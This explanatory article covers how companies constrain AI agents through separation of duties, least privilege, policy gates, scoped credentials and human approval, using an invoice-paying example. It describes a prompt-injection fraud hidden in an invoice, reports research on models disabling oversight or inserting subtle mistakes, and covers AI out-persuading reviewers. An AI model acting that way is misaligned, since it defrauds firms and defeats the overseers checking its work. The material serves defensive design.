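# Access controls and human review for AI agents in companies: separation of duties, cross-checking and stopping points

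## What these controls are and where they come from

Access controls limit what a company's AI agents can reach, and people or other programs review the agents' work before it takes effect. An *AI agent* is software in which a language model chooses steps and uses tools to carry out a task, rather than only answering questions. Companies use agents to pay invoices, change code and update customer records. These controls come mostly from accounting and computer security, and the main ideas are much older than language models.

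A mistake does harm sooner when software acts instead of answering. Jing (2026) explains in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that someone can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, whereas an agent that takes a wrong action has already taken it. For example, if a chatbot misreads a supplier's account number, the clerk who reads its answer may notice the error before sending any money, but an agent with access to the bank sends the money itself. The possible damage grows with the agent's permissions, and a company cannot remove all of those permissions because they make the agent useful. The company therefore has to add a deliberate step to the process for the checking that a clerk once did as a matter of course.

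### One invoice and the terms it needs

A hypothetical firm receives 400 supplier invoices a day. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order (the firm's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and prepares a payment. The work involves four duties: editing the bank details the firm holds for each supplier, matching invoices to orders, approving payments, and releasing the money. One clerk, or one agent with wide enough access, could do all four. But a clerk or agent that can both edit bank details and release money can send a genuine payment to any account, and one that can both match invoices and approve payments can pass a bill for goods that nobody ordered.

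*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both start and complete it. In the invoice firm, the party that changes a supplier's account number does not release payments. The everyday form is *maker and checker*, in which the maker prepares an action and a different party, the checker, approves it. For example, the agent drafts a £4,800 payment and a finance manager signs it off.

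*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access that its task needs. For example, the matching agent can read invoices and orders but cannot write to the supplier file. A firm can follow either this rule or separation of duties while breaking the other. If the firm defines the agent's task as "handle invoices from arrival to payment", least privilege lets the agent hold all four duties, which separation of duties forbids. In practice, a program gets access through a *credential*, which is a key, token or password that lets it act on another system. The firm's bank accepts instructions from any program that presents the right token, whether or not the firm meant that program to have it.

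A *commitment* is an action the company cannot easily undo, such as releasing a payment or deleting live data. A draft payment in a queue is not a commitment, because it is easy to discard. A *stopping point* is a defined place in a process where work halts until someone verifies it, and it naturally belongs just before a commitment. In the invoice firm, the day's prepared payments might wait until the manager has reviewed them. If nothing goes out without her approval, she is a *human in the loop*. If payments go out automatically while she watches a screen and can step in, she is a *human on the loop*, and she has to act quickly to stop a bad payment.

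In a *cross-check*, a second worker, human or AI, judges or repeats the work of the first. For example, a second agent matches the same invoice independently, and a clerk reviews the cases where the two agents disagree. A *policy gate* is ordinary software outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action by fixed rules, such as "escalate any payment to an account that changed in the past 30 days". However the firm reaches its decision, it should keep an *approval record*, which states who approved which exact action, on what evidence and under which rules. For an invoice, the record should give the amount, the payee's account number, the matching order and the version of the rules in force, rather than just "Manager approved invoice 2217".

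*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. A fraudster could send the firm an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank account before paying. A clerk would not see it. An agent that can only match invoices might make a bad match, while an agent that holds all four duties could carry out the whole fraud.

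### Where the rule comes from

Bookkeepers divided duties long before there were computers. If the cashier does not also keep the ledger, missing money shows up as a mismatch between the cash box and the ledger. Governments have divided duties too. Jing names a modern design after the historical Chinese Three Departments, in which one office drafted orders, another reviewed them and another carried them out.

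Armed forces apply a stricter version to acts that must be checked before they happen. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) says the two-person rule for nuclear weapons exists so that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A later instruction, *AFI91-116* (2024), requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation involving a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception, and they must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. The ability to detect errors matters as much as the number of people, because someone who cannot recognise a wrong procedure has no reason to stop it. The bookkeeper's rule exposes a theft after it happens, whereas the second person in the room can prevent the act. Releasing a payment is closer to the military case, at least where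 the firm is unlikely to recover the money.

In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles for controlling who can read or change stored information. One of them, "separation of privilege", holds that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. The owner can give the two keys to different programs, organisations or people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Because the principle covers accidents and deception as well as dishonesty, a company can decide that an AI agent should not hold both keys without settling whether a bad payment by the agent would be deliberate.

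The same principles include least privilege, because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines a control very close to a stopping point, the "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. Its purpose is to allow human judgement about whether the access is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings that help spot trouble in a design, not as absolute rules.

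Much of the early research on computer security served the military, which worried mainly about secrets getting out. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney argued that businesses worry more about whether their records are right. Their model of commercial integrity has two parts. The first, the "well-formed transaction", lets users change data only through programs that someone has certified to keep the books consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping makes a clerk post every sum twice. The second is separation of duty, under which the system holds a list of which user may run which program on which data, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.

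Clark and Wilson had a reason for the second part that goes beyond fraud. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but it usually has no way of seeing whether they agree with the world. If one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, another records the invoice and another authorises payment, then the records will tend to match reality unless those people conspire. If one person does everything, he can order from a company that does not exist and pay it. The invoice agent has the same blind spot, since it reads documents and does not stand in the warehouse. The argument found an audience quickly: NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting of October 1987 that its sponsors held in response to Clark and Wilson's paper. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,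 then the National Bureau of Standards.)

In the United States at least, the rule's current official wording is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that need separating, and to set access to its systems accordingly. The organisation decides which duties those are. According to the accompanying discussion, the aim is to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", and staff who administer access should not also administer audit. In the invoice firm, whoever grants the agent its permissions would not also control the logs of what it did.

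It is not quite clear how this wording applies to agents. AC-6, the control on least privilege, expressly covers processes acting on behalf of users, whereas AC-5 covers the duties of individuals, though its discussion also mentions roles, which an agent might fill. A minor NIST release in August 2025 revised other controls but did not change AC-5. The words "without collusion" are also hard to apply to agents. Jing cites an industry analysis which points out that a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can in effect do so by routing requests through each other. Two agents with separate accounts may meet the rule as written while still acting as one party.

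AC-5 also comes with a warning that violations can span several systems. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, give an example with agents. One agent closes sales, while others book the revenue, buy outside services and update sales commissions. Each works on its own platform with permissions that passed review, but nobody reviews the whole chain. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the margin. Acciarri and Sullivan work for the consultancy PwC, which sells help with this problem, and they do not name the company, so the case is best read as an illustration. The mechanism is still plausible, and the same thing could happen at the invoice firm if it kept supplier details in one system and payments in another, and gave an agent modest access to both.

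### Barings Bank, 1995

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson had joined its Singapore futures subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He was authorised to do arbitrage, profiting from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, and his superiors thought this carried little risk. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his own trades.

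Leeson used that position to make large unauthorised bets, mainly on Japanese share and bond prices, and to hide the losses in secret accounts, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. When the bank collapsed, they were £827 million, compared with recorded group capital of about £350 million. Closing out the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million.

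A separate back office would have made it harder for Leeson to hide his losses, because it would have compared his reports with the exchange's. A trader in that position needs the clerks to be careless or to help him. Leeson held both jobs and needed no accomplice, though the official inquiry could not establish whether he had one. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, and that the bank had failed to act (Hansard, 1995). The advice probably came in time, since the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks the losses at the end of that year might not have brought the bank down if someone had discovered them then.

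Dividing the duties might not have been enough. Leeson already depended on London for most of the money that covered the losses, and London advanced it without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position. Managers apparently believed that they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and did not ask why. They did not question the extraordinary profits from supposedly riskless trading either. Barings is therefore strong evidence that one party holding both duties can hide almost anything, but much weaker evidence that a second party will notice.

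An invoice agent that can edit bank details, release payments and mark the accounts as reconciled has the same combination of jobs that Leeson had at Barings. It could do damage without any motive, just by misreading an account number, and the books would match the mistake because the same agent wrote them. The firm might also have little time to notice. A quarter of Barings' eventual gross losses came on a single day, and an agent can repeat one error across a whole day's invoices before anybody opens a report.

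### Where opinion divides

People who accept all of this still disagree about which control companies should mainly rely on for AI agents. Some think the controls companies already use for human staff carry over, while others think limits count only when software outside the model enforces them. Some would have a person decide before each commitment. Others would have several workers, human or AI, check one another. There is also a case for asking people less often and saving their attention for exceptions. Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can help settle. Do reviewers notice errors when nearly everything they see is correct? Do checkers fail independently, or will an invoice that fools one agent also fool the next? Can an approved action, such as a payment, change after the manager has signed? How long does review take? At two minutes each, checking 400 invoices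 a day takes more than thirteen hours.

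## The view that controls for human staff carry over to AI agents

Companies already trust money, keys and customer records to people who may make mistakes or lie, and they limit the damage with restricted access, second signatures and audits. One view holds that much the same methods will work for AI agents. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this case in 2025 in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Lee was answering people who assume that organisations will hand ever more power to AI and then have to hope it is benevolent. He thinks organisations can keep most of that power by giving agents routine work while people make the larger decisions.

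### Lee's argument

Lee begins with permission requests, a control that did not work for him. He was testing Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software by running commands on the user's computer, and it asked his permission before potentially harmful actions. He often did not understand what the agent wanted to do or why, and the requests soon annoyed him, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands. His argument therefore depends on limiting what the agent can reach and reviewing what it produces, rather than on someone approving every step.

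Claude Code could reach only the files in its working directory, so even an unapproved edit could not touch his email. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules go further and run each copy of the agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. Both arrangements apply least privilege, which Lee argues suits agents better than people. An employee does many different tasks in a week and nobody can predict every file she will need, so strict limits get in her way. But a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task, give it only what that task needs, and delete it if the result is poor. The invoice firm could not practically hire a new clerk for each of its 400 daily invoices, but it could give each invoice its own copy of the agent, with access only to that invoice and its purchase order.

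For reviewing finished work, Lee points to routines that many software companies already use to catch human programmers' mistakes. The companies record every change so that they can undo it, run automatic tests, have an experienced developer read the new code, and sometimes release it to one percent of users first. How far a company goes depends on how serious an error would be, so a video game startup might skip formal review while a hospital system spends months on testing. Lee expects agents to make thorough checking cheaper, since they can write tests and leave programmers more time for review. One reader commenting on Understanding AI was less sure, because the tests he got from AI were often complicated and checked very little.

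Other high-stakes work follows a similar sequence. Someone writes a proposal, other people review it, and only then does anyone carry it out. Engineers draw up blueprints before a company builds a factory, and a medical scientist submits a study plan to a review board. The maker and checker at the invoice firm follow the same three steps. Lee expects agents to draft many such proposals and help people evaluate them, but he thinks the people who approve them will still demand proposals they can understand.

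Lee also considers agents that deceive. In December 2024 the research group Apollo Research reported that several leading models would introduce subtle mistakes or try to disable oversight when the researchers gave them conflicting goals. Lee accepts the result but thinks the problem is familiar, because organisations have long had decision makers who put their own interests first. This seems to be the strongest part of his argument, because separation of duties guards against both accidents and deception, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out. Lee does not rule out harm from agents, and he expects companies to learn by trial and error. He sets aside the possibility of an AI more powerful than the rest of humanity combined because he doubts it will arrive.

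### The competition objection

The main objection is that companies may not be able to afford the checking. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on "expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to competitors. A company might drop review even if it still believed in it, because a rival that had already dropped it could charge less.

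Lee replies that many organisations keep their oversight even though they could already be far more productive with less. In finance, health care, aviation and similar industries, the gain from moving faster is small compared with the regulatory and reputational consequences of a serious mistake. The people who sign off are rarely in a hurry, because a bad decision can end their careers and asking for more documents doesn't put their jobs at risk.

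His other reply is that review adds little delay when slow physical work follows. An agent might produce a perfect factory blueprint in five minutes, but the factory would still take months or years to build, so a week of review would hardly change the opening date. Review can also improve the plan. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise she forgot to mention an important goal, and a contractor may know something that nobody wrote down.

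These replies address delay better than they address the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppliers commonly give customers some weeks to pay, so a payment that waits a day for the manager costs the invoice firm almost nothing. But checking all 400 invoices takes thirteen hours a day, which is a real expense, and a rival that checks one in twenty avoids most of it. The factory is a single decision involving a great deal of money, so a week of scrutiny costs little relative to the sum at stake. The objection is stronger where decisions are small and numerous, which is also where companies have the most reason to use agents.

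Some decisions cannot wait. A reader of Understanding AI gave the example of a bodyguard, whose client would not want him to pause for approval. Lee conceded that physical combat is one of the harder cases. He expects militaries to automate some decisions with bad consequences, but he thinks generals will still decide matters such as how many drones to send.

A newer version of the objection does not require anyone to cut back on review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the unchecked decisions in a company as

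$$(1 - s_v)\,L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of work that agents carry out and $s_v$ is, roughly, the share that the company can verify. The argument is that $L_a$ grows in proportion to computing power, while the capacity to verify grows more slowly because it needs scarce human attention, experience and tools that take time to build. For example, suppose the invoice firm properly checks 100 of its 400 invoices, leaving 300 unchecked. If its business grows to 1,600 invoices and it doubles its checking to 200, then 1,400 go unchecked and the checked share falls from 25% to 12.5%. The firm has increased its checking and is still more exposed than before. Sales and output figures would not show the difference until something went wrong. This is a theoretical argument, and actual companies may behave differently, but it does not need managers to be reckless.

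Lee's first reply also depends on rules that someone must make and enforce. A bank keeps its review partly because regulators would punish it for stopping. Bengio and colleagues want more rules of this kind for advanced AI, including legal liability for developers and limits on the autonomy of AI in key roles. They warn that companies may cut corners without such rules. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, at least about regulated industries.

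A reader raised a related worry with Lee, that workers who keep hearing about "superhuman AI" will defer to it, as people often defer to experts. Lee pointed to the lawyers who filed AI-written briefs without checking them. Some got into serious trouble, and he thought the profession had learned to double-check. The reader accepted this but noted that law and medicine have institutions that push back. An accounts department has auditors, whose powers depend on the law.

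### Where an agent differs from an employee

An employee who steals from the invoice firm can be fired and jailed. An AI agent has no job or liberty to lose, so the threat of punishment does not directly affect it. Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, address this difference in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They use the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, as a list of harms to avoid. They then look for ways to prevent those harms in software, rather than manage software with incentives and penalties.

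Part of Desai and Riedl's answer is the API, the defined interface through which one program asks another for data or an action. For example, if an agent can reach the supplier file only through an interface that offers no way to change a bank account, it cannot change one, whatever it has read in an invoice. This limits the agent more firmly than fear of dismissal limits a clerk. Desai and Riedl also find that the law's duties of loyalty, including the duty to avoid conflicts of interest, are missing from current computer science, and they want developers to include them when they train models. If they are right, controls that restrict access carry over from employees to agents fairly well, but those that rely on deterrence need a replacement.

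Separation of duties also depends on telling the parties apart, which companies usually do by login. If the invoice agent works under a clerk's login, it can do everything the clerk can, and its actions appear in the log under the clerk's name. If the manager then lets another agent use her login to clear her approval queue, the payment system records the clerk as maker and the manager as checker, although no person has looked at the invoice.

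In *Transforming Risk to Resilience with Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a newsletter from Baylor University's business school, Afiz Lawal, a graduate student with experience in risk management, argues that auditors should subject agents to separation of duties, access reviews and logging "just like any privileged employee". Lawal also advises giving each agent its own identity, with a named person responsible for it. This is opinion, not a professional standard, but the separate identity does fix the problem with the login.

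Agents are also faster than the people who check them. Desai and Riedl note that this speed might lead agents to err more often and at greater cost than human agents do. Many financial controls detect errors only afterwards, as in an illustrative case from *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) by COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies. An accounting team uses generative AI to record expected expenses each month. A supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the model misses the change, and the team discovers the gap when it compares figures at the end of the month. The delay is tolerable because accountants can correct an entry, but at the invoice firm a month-end check would come after the money had gone.

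Another difference is that an agent can change without warning. COSO says a vendor's update can alter how a system performs, sometimes without visible notice. In another of its cases, such an update makes a tool for finding contract clauses less accurate, and the legal team restores the old version within 24 hours. A manager who has watched a clerk work carefully for five years can reasonably check her less. An agent's good record is weaker evidence of how it will perform once the vendor has replaced the model, even if its name and login stay the same.

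### Whether an agent could persuade its reviewer

Another reader of Understanding AI argued that Lee's controls would fail against a sufficiently capable AI. Confinement works only if the agent cannot break out, and human approval only if the agent cannot talk the human into approving. Lee replied that he does not share some people's strong intuition that intelligence can overcome every obstacle. Some agents did leave their permitted scope in 2026, and there is now some evidence about AI persuasion.

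*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

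| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. Without these restrictions, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

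The number of claims seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 under the restrictions, and conditions with more claims generally produced larger shifts. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and a higher share of false claims barely affected whether people thought their partner had made things up.

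In the fourth experiment, people talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, most of these effects had faded. The AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading does little to protect a company, because a manager needs to be persuaded only long enough to approve a payment.

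These experiments differ considerably from invoice approval. The participants were giving opinions or small sums of money, whereas a manager can compare an invoice with the order and knows that software prepared it. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which a company would not tell an invoice agent to do, though a fraudster might through a prompt injection. The study does not show how often an agent could get a false invoice past a reviewer. But it gives companies reason to worry about managers who decide mainly by reading the agent's own explanation, since a long explanation full of specific claims may convince them whether or not the claims are true.

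The invoice firm could instead show her the order, the invoice and the history of the supplier's bank details directly from its records. Shorter explanations might also help, but the experiment restricted length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects. Even with both restrictions, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### How auditors apply the view

In the United States, the main legal duty on financial controls comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires a public company's management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting each year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, defines this control as including reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. The duty has no exception for AI. If the invoice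 firm were listed on an American stock exchange and its agent handled sums large enough to matter to the accounts, management would have to include the agent's work in its assessment.

Companies commonly make this assessment against COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of 2013. In February 2026, COSO released non-binding guidance that applies the framework's 17 principles to generative AI. The accounting firm KPMG explains in *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) that the guidance is neither a formal control framework nor an update to the 2013 one, and that each company should adapt it to its circumstances.

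COSO largely shares Lee's view that existing controls can be extended to AI. It wants every AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the outcome. It would separate the people who configure the AI from those who approve its output. It says human checking should be proportionate to the risk, and reviewers should treat the AI's output as a claim that needs evidence. But COSO also wants companies to manage the model and its settings like other IT, with access controls and documented approval for changes, which is not how they manage a clerk. The invoice firm would need both kinds of control, treating the agent as a worker when dividing up duties and as software when the vendor releases an update.

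In one of COSO's examples, which resembles the invoice firm, an agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. A person reviews everything else. Changing the threshold requires approval from several parties, and afterwards staff check a sample of the results. These precautions are necessary because an employee who could lower the threshold alone could keep most entries from human review without touching a transaction. COSO also warns that an agent that routes work between people can create conflicts between duties by itself.

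Under the guidance, a company "relies" on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a financial control works. In COSO's example, the AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and management approves them using only the AI's output. The company then has to keep records of the prompt, the settings and the model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching on all or some of the items and documents the review, the company is not relying on the AI in this sense, and auditors may expect less evidence about it. At the invoice firm, having the manager sign based on the agent's report alone would take less time each day than having a clerk redo some of the matches, but the firm would have to prove that the agent works.

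At larger public companies, section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to attest to management's assessment. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many of these companies. Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* reports that only "large accelerated filers" would still need the attestation, and that the threshold for this class would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors). *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*, from the Center for Audit Quality, cites an SEC estimate that about 60% of the companies now subject to attestation would become exempt. The Center represents auditors, who have an interest in keeping this work.

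The exempt companies would mostly be small. According to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, about 81% of all reporting companies would fall below the new line, but they account for only about 6.5% of total public float. Their management would still have to assess internal controls (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Transformative Capital Markets Reforms*). The law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules on the most advanced of the SEC's proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026), so the existing duty still applies as of October 2026.

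If the SEC adopts the change, a mid-sized company could put agents in charge of its payments and assess its own controls on them without an auditor's attestation. Lee's reply to the competition objection relied on regulation making carelessness expensive, and the change would make carelessness somewhat less expensive for these companies.

### European and Singaporean rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These systems include many that companies use for hiring or for judging a person's creditworthiness. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Paying supplier invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not normally apply to the invoice agent.

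The Act has a version of the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and this exception could cover many of the most likely uses.

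None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy from the start, make particular people accountable for it, and define the points at which a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. It also warns that reviewers may come to trust the system too readily. The framework is voluntary, but companies' ordinary legal duties still apply.

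### Who answers for a mistake that an employee approved

Suppose the invoice agent misreads an account number, the finance manager approves the £4,800 payment, and the money goes to a stranger. The firm still owes its supplier £4,800, whether the manager or the agent made the error. It will probably have to pay again and try to recover the first payment. The agent cannot owe anything, because the law does not treat it as a person.

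Desai and Riedl mention a well-known case in which Air Canada's customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This was a small claim about something a chatbot wrote, so the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere or settle what happens when an agent acts. Still, a company is unlikely to escape a debt by blaming its own software.

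Inside the firm, the manager may have to answer for her approval. COSO recommends clear consequences for negligent oversight of AI systems. Employment law and her contract will determine whether her employer can do more than discipline her. The approval record matters a great deal because it shows what information she had. If it shows that she approved the payment even though the account number on the invoice differed from the one in the supplier file, the case against her is fairly strong. If she had two minutes and a summary from the agent saying that everything matched, much of the fault lies with whoever designed the process.

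At a listed American company, the matter would also concern the chief executive and chief financial officer. They personally certify the company's financial reports and their evaluation of its controls, and they cannot pass that duty to an agent or a junior manager. KPMG advises companies that find a problem in an AI's design or output to consider whether it also reveals a deficiency in their controls. The misdirected £4,800 might be a trivial sum and still show that the same error could get through on a much larger invoice.

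Personal responsibility supports Lee's argument only when reviewers can delay a decision to look further. He expects the people who sign off to be careful because a bad decision could ruin them, and he has in mind executives who can call another meeting or ask for another document. A finance manager with 400 invoices in her queue may be just as afraid of a mistake but unable to slow the work down. Naming her as the approver then gives the firm somebody to blame but not much of a check. COSO's condition that an owner should have authority as well as accountability could reasonably extend to reviewers.

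The law is less settled when an agent goes beyond what anyone approved. Suppose the invoice agent emails a supplier and accepts a price increase. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines an agent as a "person" who acts for another, which appears to exclude software. Some legal scholars want to treat software agents like human ones, while Desai and Riedl think it is wrong to apply agency law directly. A court that did apply it might hold the firm to the price increase if the supplier reasonably believed that the agent had authority to agree. If the court treated the agent as a tool, the email would be the firm's own message, and the firm would have to argue that it should be excused because of its mistake. The firm could lose either way, but it would need different evidence to defend itself.

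A claim against the model's vendor is also uncertain and will depend heavily on the contract. There is also no settled legal standard for how closely a manager must check an agent's work before a court would consider her approval careful.

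## The view that limits must be enforced outside the model

A company can tell its AI agent to ask a manager before making any payment. The model reads this instruction at the start of each task and will often follow it. But the model also reads the invoice, including anything a fraudster has hidden there, and if it tries to pay without asking, the instruction cannot stop the payment. Supporters of a stricter approach therefore want the limit enforced by software that the agent cannot change. The agent can request any action, but the software decides whether the action happens.

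Jing, whose study tests this approach, writes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism". OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security standards, takes the same position. According to Jing, its 2026 standard for AI systems requires ordinary program logic or a policy engine, never the model itself, to decide what an agent may access. Lee would also confine agents but relies heavily on people to review their output, whereas this view relies mainly on confinement.

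### Identity and credentials

Software can apply limits to an agent only if it can tell which agent is making a request. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity and then asking whom it works for. The matching agent at the invoice firm works for the whole business, so it acts under its own name, with the permissions for its job.

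Suppose the finance manager also has an assistant agent that looks things up for her. Thakker would have each of its requests carry both identities, and the system would allow only what both of them may do:

$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{assistant}} \cap P_{\text{manager}}$$

where each $P$ is a set of permitted actions. If the manager may approve payments and the assistant may only read them, the assistant cannot approve one on her behalf. If the assistant can read payroll files that she cannot, she does not gain access to them by asking it. The log shows both names, so an auditor can tell her own actions from those the assistant took for her.

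An agent's identity offers little protection if others can use its credential. Companies often give an agent a fixed key that works for months because this is the quickest way to get it running. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that such a key does not prove who is using it. Anyone who finds a copy can use it, and copies turn up in configuration files and logs. The key also tends to give access to a whole service when the agent needs only a small part of it.

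A safer credential covers one task and soon expires. For invoice 2217, the matching agent might receive a token that lets it read that invoice and its purchase order for five minutes. Someone who found the token the next day could do nothing with it. The firm can also tie a token to the machine that requested it, so that a copy won't work on any other machine. Thakker warns that an agent with short-lived tokens still has a long-lived secret if it also holds a "refresh token", which it can exchange for new ones.

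The firm can go further and never let the agent hold the credential. The agent sends its request to a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the credential and passes the request on. This prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but it does not prevent misuse. A proxy that adds the credential to every request will do so even when the agent is following a fraudster's instructions. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because it has authority that someone else tricks it into using. The proxy therefore has to check which agent sent each request, what the request would do and where it is going.

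### From a request to an action

A policy gate makes that decision. It works best when the agent fills in fixed fields, such as the supplier, amount and invoice number, instead of writing a free-form command. The gate can then compare each field with the firm's records and, for example, refuse a payment to a supplier that is not on file. Jing's gate also blocks an action if it requests a person's approval and nobody answers in time.

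The gate is ordinary software, so it does not follow instructions hidden in an invoice. It also returns the same result for the same request, whichever model makes it. This partly addresses COSO's concern about vendors who update a model without notice, because the rules stay the same even if the new model makes different requests. A gate can check 1,600 invoices almost as easily as 400, so for rules that software can apply, checking can keep up as the business grows.

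The gate is useless if the agent can contact the bank directly. The firm therefore has a separate program, the *executor*, make the payments. The executor holds the only credential that the bank accepts, and it sends a payment only after confirming that the gate allowed it. An agent that has been completely deceived by a fraudster still cannot pay him itself, because it has no credential.

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, such as the virtual machines that Codex and Jules use. The operating system enforces these limits. The gate checks the requests an agent submits, while the sandbox also covers actions the agent might take without submitting one, such as running a program it wrote. At the invoice firm, the matching agent's sandbox would let it open a folder of invoices and contact the purchasing system, but any attempt to reach the bank would fail.

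Someone other than the agent should also keep a log of each request, decision and result. If the agent cannot edit the log, the firm can use it to find out what happened after a bad payment, though not to prevent one. The log must also be complete. When Jing had two programs write to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without any warning. With eight programs, the loss was 31.32%. Making the programs take turns stopped the loss, but each write then took about four and a half times as long. A firm that starts a fresh copy of the agent for every invoice, as Lee suggests, would have many programs writing at once and could easily lose records in the same way.

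### What NIST recommends

Much of the official American work on these questions comes from NIST, which spent 2026 considering how existing identity rules should apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, and how anyone can set least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo says respondents disagreed over whether agents need new standards or adaptations of the old ones, though more favoured adaptation.

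NIST gives firmer advice in its August blog post. It wants companies to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie these to the person or system operating the agent. It warns against sharing people's logins with agents, giving agents long-lived keys or broad access, and running them under a user's local account. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

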